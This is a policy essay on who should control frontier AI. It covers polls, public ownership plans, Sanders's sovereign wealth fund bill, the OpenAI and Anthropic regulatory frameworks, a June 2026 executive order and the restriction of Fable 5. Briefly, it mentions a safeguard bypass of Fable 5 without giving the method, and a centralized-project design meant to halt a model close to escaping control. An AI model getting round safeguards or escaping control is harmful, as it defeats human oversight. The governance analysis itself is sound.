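In November 2026 the argument widened to whether AI systems should eventually make some of the decisions themselves. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February he had argued that people should let AI take over decisions that lives depend on, once society has had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he had imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if that led to worse decisions.

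The reasoning for a handover to AI resembles the case for self-driving cars. If a machine demonstrably prevents more deaths than a person, insisting on the person looks irrational, or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Ball, who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that people working on AI safety very commonly expected a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

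Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it was often desirable to let it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did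 not address his earlier remarks.

The executives seem to agree more than their exchange suggested, since none publicly supports government by AI and all sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei's distinction is useful, but many cases fall between its two categories. An AI that decides which patient gets the next donated liver is completing a task, but it is also applying a rule about whose life comes first, and a public body would normally set that rule.

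The argument from accountability suggests judging such cases by whether elected officials can change the rule and take the decision back. Officials also need to understand what they have delegated, because a legal right to overrule a system is of little use if they cannot tell when it has gone wrong. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

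### What the public wants

Wiblin argued that Luckey's appeal to democracy backfires because the public wanted companies to be able to limit military use. He relied on a survey of 1,563 American adult citizens that The Economist/YouGov (2026) ran from March 6 to 9. Asked which of two statements came closer to their views, 44 percent chose the one that would let AI companies set limits on what the military does with their products. A quarter chose the one that would let the military use AI "any way it wants", and 32 percent were not sure. YouGov (2026) reported that Democrats favoured the companies by 64 percent to 10 and Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24.

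Other polls from those weeks found similar results. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), based on 1,976 adults interviewed on February 25, found that 53 percent would let companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent would require them to give the military full access. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, polled 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8, and 53 percent said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations.

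These results show that many Americans disliked what the Pentagon was doing, but not that Americans want companies to set military policy. The YouGov question gave people a choice between the company and the military and left out Congress, so some of the 44 percent might have preferred a law.

Polls about general trust are discouraging for both AI companies and government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had overtaken Republicans since 2024 in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI, presumably because the presidency had changed parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which more people trusted neither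 party on AI than trusted either one. The University of Southern California's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) compared trust in technology companies and the national government, but only on data centres. Yet Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that large majorities supported strong federal powers.

| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
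|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, US adults | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none (62% in 2024) |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block a risky AI system | 80% in favour |
| Labow | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Which party would handle AI better | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none |
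| Navigator Research | October 1–5, Americans | Up to three bodies most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international body 21%, none of them 17% |
| University of Southern California | October, 2,980 Americans | Trust to serve society's interest on data centres | No trust at all in big tech 71%, in the national government 59% |

People can without contradiction want the government to have a power and doubt that the present government will use it well. In the Navigator poll, the favourite regulators were experts from outside both the government and the industry. But experts can block a release only if a law gives them that power, and in practice only a government can enforce that law. The polls fit best with a public authority that elected politicians create and give some independence.

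Support for rules may also be weaker than polls suggest, because many poll questions about safety don't mention a tradeoff. In a Quinnipiac poll that did, 86 percent still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

### When the executive acts alone

Luckey asks about "elected leaders" as one group, but in the United States the president can act where Congress has not. Hegseth, who issued the order against Anthropic, is an appointee who answers to the president. The president was elected but cannot run for a third term, so voters can punish only his party. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) presents the episode as a sign of gridlock and of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply.

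The arguments for government authority do not apply equally to an order like Hegseth's. Thompson's argument from power applies in full, because a state can crush a rival with or without a statute. The argument from accountability applies less strongly, and the argument from consent hardly applies if no legislature has debated the rule and the official gives no public reasons. Someone who supports government authority because the public should decide has little reason to defend such an order.

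People who disagree about Anthropic agree that the remedy is legislation. Thompson wants new laws on surveillance and stronger oversight. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that if the public finds certain military uses of AI unacceptable, it needs new legal limits on them. They would also strengthen the law on government purchasing so that officials cannot so easily force a company to give way. They think nobody should assume that either the Pentagon or Anthropic is acting in the public's interest.

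Legislatures can be slow, so a dangerous model might appear before they act. An emergency order is easier to justify if it is based on an existing statute, states reasons that a court can examine, and expires unless legislators renew it. The June directive against Anthropic ended after 18 days, but according to the company, it included no detailed explanation of the danger.

### People without a vote

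About 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, so if its government took the final say from American companies, the decision would pass from unelected executives to officials whom most of humanity had no part in electing. Gizmodo made a similar point when it asked which government Altman had in mind, since OpenAI operates in all but seven countries.

The Pentagon dispute shows how easily both sides can overlook foreigners. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but in the same statement it supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Neither the company's terms nor the Pentagon's would have protected foreigners abroad from mass surveillance. The June directive went further and required that foreign nationals specifically lose access.

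Foreigners can still act through their own governments. The EU can restrict or recall a model on its market, which is large enough to give companies a strong reason to comply. Smaller countries have less leverage. Canada summoned OpenAI executives in early 2026 after learning that the company's systems had flagged a user who later committed a mass shooting, and that the company had not told the authorities. Canada received a promise of "new protocols". A country that bans a model outright can still suffer a cyberattack by someone using it elsewhere.

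The argument from consent therefore leads beyond national governments. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, an American law is only a partial answer, although it gives more people a say than a company's board does. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that powerful AI should be under international oversight, and Landemore's proposed citizens' assembly would be independent of national governments. Neither idea is backed by an institution that could overrule a frontier developer. For now, most people outside the United States depend on American officials or executives to consider their interests but have no power to remove them.

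## The case for public ownership or a government-run project

Altman has suggested that a government might be the better builder of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. This goes further than giving officials the final say. A regulator can block a release but cannot choose what a company builds next, and the public has a claim on the profits only through tax. Supporters of public ownership want the government to choose what gets built, the public to have a claim on the profits beyond tax, or both.

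Under the four main proposals, a government could build its own model and leave the private ones alone, turn failed AI companies into national laboratories, bring all frontier development into one project under its control, or take shares in companies that otherwise stay private. How much control the shares give the public depends almost entirely on how many it holds and whether they carry votes.

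| Proposal | Decision rights that move to a public body | What companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| A public model beside private ones | All six, but only for the public model | All six for their own models |
| Failed companies become national laboratories | All six for those companies' models | All six at any surviving private lab |
| A single government-run project | Training, safety spending, release, uses and weights for all frontier models | Profits from government contracts, and smaller models |
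| Half of each company's shares, with votes | Half of the profits, and influence over the rest through the board | Daily management |
| 5 percent of the shares, with no special rights | A twentieth of the profits | Nearly everything else |

### A public model beside private ones

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) describes several possible forms of public AI, all open to the public. It could be a national agency, like a health service, or a public option that competes with private firms. It could also work like a library, giving people access to several models and help using them.

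The main argument for public AI is that a government that has trained and run a model will understand the companies it regulates better than one that has only read their reports. Independent researchers could also study the internals of a very large model, which private developers rarely allow. And a public service would give businesses a backup. If every firm that processes medical records relied on the same private model, a change in the developer's policies could disrupt them all.

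But few people will use the model unless it is good. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and companies now spend so much that keeping up has become harder. Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. None of these countries has a frontier developer, however.

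Public AI also gives the government no control over anyone else's model. A public model does not make the others any safer, though fewer people may use them.

### National laboratories after a crash

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a more drastic proposal, that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors conclude the companies are worth little. They argued that private AI companies may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months. The best models behave much alike, which keeps prices down, and competitors a few months behind give similar models away.

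Schneier and Sanders would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities with regulated charges, like water companies. The public labs would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop duplicating each other's training projects. They would also stop pursuing AGI and try to make AI more useful to society.

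Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which went public in the autumn. OpenAI looks financially weaker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cited internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026, and later press reports put its adjusted operating loss at nearly $11 billion in the third quarter alone.

The plan has a bigger limitation on the question of who should steer transformative AI, because a company about to build it would probably be worth trillions of dollars, so the condition for taking it over would never arise. The plan could still matter if a crash came before then. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists the British railway mania of the 1840s among past booms that ended badly for investors, but the railways still went on to change the country.

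If the companies failed, somebody would probably buy their assets, as one reader of the essay objected. But the most likely buyers are other technology giants, which would leave even fewer companies in control of frontier AI.

### One government-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a single government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle AI far more capable than people. He argued that a start-up could not protect the model weights from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not control a power comparable to a nuclear arsenal. The companies might stay private and work for the government as Lockheed Martin does, since he did not expect a literal takeover.

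Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. As of late 2026, private companies still control the most advanced AI systems.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. Work would stop at checkpoints, including before a training run, before staff start using the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. Work could resume only if a supermajority of a civilian-led board of technical experts approved.

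Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that giving junior staff this power makes sabotage easier, but waiting for permission could be worse if a model were about to escape control. Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause at some point.

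A single government-run project could keep to its limits more easily than a company can. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A project that had absorbed every American frontier lab would have no domestic rivals, although it would still have foreign ones. But government control does not by itself make people careful, and state-owned industries have also had terrible accidents.

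The board would need Congress to give it authority, but the president might be able to start the project without Congress. Ball would use the Defense Production Act only to buy computing power. Read literally, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the act might also let the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and take so much of the computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work in practice. If it did, the quickest way to start a government project would bypass the legislation that gives the board its veto.

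### Shares for the public

The most detailed plan for public shareholding is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, such as Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource like oil, because companies trained it on humanity's books, songs and conversations. But the comparison is loose, because much of the training material has identifiable authors. The fund would pay an American novelist no more than any other American, and it would pay a foreign novelist nothing.

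The levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI chips and other computing equipment, data centres or advanced robotics. The company would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so somebody who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. Founders could not keep control through a class of shares with extra votes, because the Treasury would get half of that class as well. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would owe the Treasury the same number.

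A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work. Google, for example, would presumably have to split its AI models from its advertising business.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would choose as many company directors as its shares allowed, and those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of the other shareholders' returns.

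According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a yearly payout of 5 percent from the fund could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the source of the cash is less clear. Fast-growing companies tend to pay small dividends or none, and the bill doesn't allow payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares.

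Roll Call (2026) described the bill, now numbered S. 4825, as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill expires when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and the president could still veto it.

President Trump prefers voluntary deals. On June 5 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he described as "a partnership in this revolution". His administration has done this in other industries, and Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that it holds stakes in about 20 private companies. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, it has acquired such stakes by converting government loans into shares and by using the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories. The Congressional Research Service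 found that, as of July, the White House had published no details of a plan for AI.

OpenAI has reportedly offered a stake of its own. In early July the Financial Times reported talks about giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, under a scheme in which every leading American lab would give the same share. Tom's Hardware described the proposed vehicle as similar to Alaska's fund and put OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation of $852 billion. The Decoder added that the talks were still at a "conceptual" stage after more than a year and that the plan might need an act of Congress. The Next Web (2026) traced the idea to a policy paper that OpenAI published in April.

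### What 5 percent buys, and what 50 percent buys

If a government owns 5 of a company's 100 shares and the company pays out $1 billion in dividends, the government receives $50 million. But if each share carries one vote and every share votes, the government needs 46 more votes for a majority, and it loses 95 to 5 when all the other owners disagree with it.

Now suppose the company issues 100 new shares to the government, as the Sanders bill would require. The government would then own half of the 200 shares and receive $500 million of the same dividend. If every other owner voted against it, the vote would tie, so the government could block a proposal but not force one through. In practice, some shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 10 private shares didn't vote, the government would win by 100 to 90. Where shareholders fill each board seat by a simple vote, it could win every seat,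 and its directors could then decide whether to release a model. Control of the board matters because shareholders hardly ever vote on a release themselves.

The income also differs greatly. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would bring in about $2 billion, or roughly $6 per American. Even if every lab contributed, the dividend would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI.

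However, the size of a stake doesn't determine who has control. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, but Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that OpenAI's non-profit parent remained in control. A small stake can also carry special powers, as the US government's stake in US Steel does. Chinese government investments in AI firms often carry some decision rights too, according to the Congressional Research Service. Judging OpenAI's offer therefore requires knowing its terms as well as its size.

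### The price

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost nearly $3 trillion, based on OpenAI's March valuation and the $2 trillion Anthropic was seeking. That is about fourteen times the research portfolio Congress manages, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. The government would then have to keep paying for chips and electricity. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI investment in the United States will be close to $600 billion in 2026.

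Supporters have ways to avoid paying full price for the AI companies. Schneier and Sanders would wait for a crash, the Sanders bill would take new shares without paying for them, and a central project could hire the companies as contractors. But the government would still have to cover the running costs, which it could avoid only by building less. Schneier and Sanders would do this by limiting training according to its cost and public benefit. That might be sensible, but the government could then lose the lead to any private or foreign developer that kept spending.

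Senator Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government will not. The Treasury could not lose money it had never paid, but the levy would make it harder for the companies to raise more money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the Treasury, sells $10 billion of new shares. It must give the Treasury as many shares as it sells. The company is now worth $110 billion and the Treasury's half is worth $55 billion, so the Treasury has gained $5 billion at the expense of the existing private shareholders. AI labs raise money constantly, so they would face this cost repeatedly.

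A defender could reply that slowing investment is one of the bill's aims. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the hope for a fund that keeps growing and one day pays for health care and housing.

### Keeping the staff

Much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, who could leave if a government took it over. Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave for any private lab that could still pay more. Perhaps few labs could after a general crash, but if only one or two companies had failed, Google could hire the best researchers within weeks.

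The Sanders bill would leave salaries alone but make it more expensive to pay people in shares, since the company would owe the Treasury one share for every share it gave an engineer. A central project using contractors could keep private-sector pay, and some people would join out of patriotism or because it would be the only place in the country to do frontier work. But the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to accept a contract, can't compel the company's engineers to stay in their jobs.

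This objection is weakest against public AI, which can start small and does not need to match the leading labs, but that smaller scale also limits what it can achieve.

### The owner as regulator

Kalash's worry about states that own what they regulate applies to OpenAI's offer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a financial interest when it decides whether to limit a model's release. The offer became public days after the government had pressed OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The talks had reportedly begun more than a year earlier, so the offer was probably not a response to that pressure, but the timing shows how closely the government's roles as owner and regulator would overlap.

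The conflict grows with the government's stake. If delaying a model cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion on paper, and one with half the shares would lose over $42 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow.

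A public fund that holds only AI shares would give officials a stronger reason to avoid delaying a company's product than taxes do. Governments already have an interest in companies' success because they tax profits, and the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent is well above the 5 percent that OpenAI is offering. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, so delaying one company's product hardly affects it. The fund would fall on the day the delay was announced, and millions of people might see the difference in their next payment.

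The usual remedy is to separate the shareholder from the regulator. Kalash's fund would do this by giving up control, since its votes would be capped or suspended. Sanders wants control as well as income, so his bill puts the shares under the commission. Its members may not own stock in AI companies, and they may not work for one until five years after they leave. The bill instructs the commission to consider public safety as well as solvency, so it might vote to delay a dangerous model even if the fund lost money. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

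Owning half of every company also creates a competition problem. The government's directors would sit on the boards of rival firms and pursue the same goals. American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, for much the same reason. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the firms' competitive behaviour, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

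The ban could also defeat one of the bill's main purposes. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", and executives at the leading labs increasingly say that none of them can safely slow down alone. A commission with half the votes at every lab would be well placed to slow them all together, but voting for the same delay at each company would arguably be coordinating competitors. An ordinary law that set one release rule for everyone would avoid the problem, and the government could pass it without owning any shares.

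## Proposals that divide the decisions between companies and governments

A law that sets one release rule for every developer must still specify who tests the models and who decides how to respond to worrying results, and these can be different bodies. Most proposals for dividing these jobs leave AI companies in private hands and give governments some power over dangerous models. They differ mainly on what a government must show before it can use that power.

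| Scheme | Who decides whether to train a model | Who decides whether to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | The company, unless the host government halts development | The company, unless the host government blocks the product |
| Radical optionality | The company | The company, until a serious danger leads the government to use powers it has prepared |
| Regulatory markets | The company, under a licensed private regulator's rules | The company, under the same rules |
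| Allied partnership | Companies at first, later a joint project of the US, its allies and companies | Companies at first, later perhaps regulators |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company | The company, after a compulsory government evaluation |
| Anthropic's framework | The company | The company, unless an agency or court finds a listed violation |
| US practice since June 2026 | The company | The company, after a voluntary review, but the government has intervened |

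### Private companies with owners everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to one or more private companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The companies would choose what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. The host government, presumably the American one, could block a product or halt work on more advanced models until the companies met its safety standards. The government would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

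Other governments could buy shares and regulate the company's products within their own borders. Bostrom suggests putting some of the data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the US government broke its promises.

Bostrom expects property rights to hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if the arrangement collapsed. Rival states could also invest in the leading project, which might make them a little less desperate to beat it, though he does not expect them to give up their own projects as a result.

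Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer to the world than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership.

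Both figures are very high, and the comparison assumes that people would own AGI in roughly the same proportions as they own other shares. A Kenyan farmer with no savings would have no direct say under either arrangement, although a charity or her government could buy shares on her behalf. Richer people could also buy more votes, and the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth.

The promise not to nationalise protects investors less than it seems to, because a government that can block a company's products can destroy much of its value without taking any shares. Foreign shareholders might not even be able to use their company's products. The order against Fable 5, for example, shut out foreign nationals wherever they lived. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales abroad, but replies that rivals would have even more reason to build their own AGI if they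 owned no part of the American one.

Bostrom thinks ordinary rule-making could not keep up if AI advanced very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company developing it or meet its leaders regularly. The company might then be private mainly in the sense that its shareholders collected the profits.

### Powers prepared in advance

Bostrom's model depends on a host government that knows when to step in. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) concentrates on how a government could learn that. It proposes that governments avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

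A transparency rule makes a company publish information, such as its safety plan, while a reporting rule makes it give information to an agency in confidence and can therefore cover trade secrets. Winter and Bullock want both kinds of rule first, followed by independent audits. They would also protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even when the company has broken no law.

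These proposals favor having an agency define which models count as frontier models, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

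Winter and Bullock argue that a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would justify almost any public expense that made the change go slightly better. They apply this argument only to measures that barely slow the companies down, although taken literally it would support nearly any measure with a small chance of helping.

A bigger worry is that officials could misuse a power they were meant to keep in reserve. Winter and Bullock would have the government act "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but someone has to judge when that is. They would limit the agency's authority and have Congress and the White House oversee it, but this would do little to reassure a company in a dispute with the White House. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a condition written down in advance occurs, which is a better safeguard.

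They also warned in April 2026 that an unprepared government might regulate harshly and incompetently, and the events of June partly supported that warning. The Biden administration had proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. AI companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. When Commerce moved against Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, it had to rely on a power designed for exports.

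### Licensed private regulators

A government that cannot hire enough experts could license private firms to regulate AI companies. This is the idea behind regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark before he co-founded Anthropic. The government sets a target, such as the number of accidents it will tolerate from self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and each AI company must hire one of them. The private regulator writes detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them, and it can lose its licence if they miss the government's target.

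Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to reach the target. But it could also reward the most lenient regulators, since companies choose and pay their own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to be generous to the banks that paid them.

If accidents are common, a government can catch a lenient regulator by counting them. It cannot do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require many of the experts it could not hire. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones.

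### An allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments could gradually take on more of the decisions. Companies would start by notifying their government before a frontier training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually training runs might need approval, as some rocket launches do. Regulators could also come to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. Meanwhile, the United States and its allies would set up a joint project with companies, beginning with a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would expand it and eventually merge the remaining projects into it.

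The governments would get their leverage from chips. Only developers that accepted oversight could gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, and only countries with certified rules could import them. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the rules.

Belfield argues that an allied project could be more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single country. Unlike an American project, it would give people in allied countries some say through their own governments. China would be excluded, at least until the last phase, when the allies would seek agreements with their adversaries.

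The argument from cost has weakened because the leading developers have so far found the money for frontier training runs, which Belfield expected to become too expensive for almost any company. He also acknowledges that the case for his schemes would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Governments can count chips, but they cannot easily detect algorithmic improvements that reduce the number needed.

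### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for regulation eight days apart in June 2026. Both wanted compulsory testing of the most capable models, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The company would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. Federal law would replace state laws on the same frontier risks.

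The blueprint begins by saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, yet it leaves each release decision to the company. Those positions are compatible because a legislature could choose to give companies that decision by law. But OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its review deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware. Congress could then weaken the review by underfunding CAISI, without changing the law.

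Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* with options for blocking a model's release. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then review each developer's risk assessment and publish an opinion.

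Under the main option, an agency could act if the company had not completed or published the required work, or if the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company, or given too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluator or the company itself found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

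OpenAI would let a release go ahead if government testers run late, while Anthropic would let the agency stop a release if an independent evaluator had not had enough time to evaluate it properly.

Anthropic also suggests ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The law could require the agency to sue the company instead of acting alone, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It could also bar the agency from acting on its own judgment of the risk. That would make a politically motivated ban much harder, but it would also make the government depend heavily on evaluators, whom companies might choose for their leniency. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

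Anthropic's plan is stricter than OpenAI's, but both companies have an interest in the details. OpenAI's plan would spare it from having to follow differing state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding those laws unless federal law is at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what OpenAI's regime needs to work does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

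Other companies want a smaller role for government. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a Google plan for an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early limits on models themselves and defended open weights.

### The June 2026 executive order

On the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. According to the text published by the White House, it should work like this:

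1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a secret test of the model's cyber abilities.
3. If it is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting defenders of critical infrastructure use the model early.
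5. The developer releases the model to the public when it likes, because the order creates no duty to obtain permission.

The order allows for review up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release as news reports often say, so the government might see a model well over 30 days before the public does. After lobbying, the administration reportedly cut this period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

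The order gave officials 60 days to work out the terms. On August 4 they showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies but did not plan to make it public, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order makes the test and its threshold secret, but not the framework.

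This secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that were included in the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A start-up that hopes to build a covered model cannot plan for a process whose rules it has not read. 高 reported that by early August the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the arrangement together, with no single official or department in charge.

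### Who restricted Fable 5, and by what right

The best-known American intervention took place outside this review, which the government had not yet finished designing. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected cyber defenders. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

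The two sides disagree about what happened next. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when asked. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic then chose to switch the models off for everyone.

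Commerce acted under export law, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It did not have to hold a public hearing or find that Anthropic had broken a rule. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16. On June 15, Rozenshtein called the legal theory plausible on its face and described the case as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

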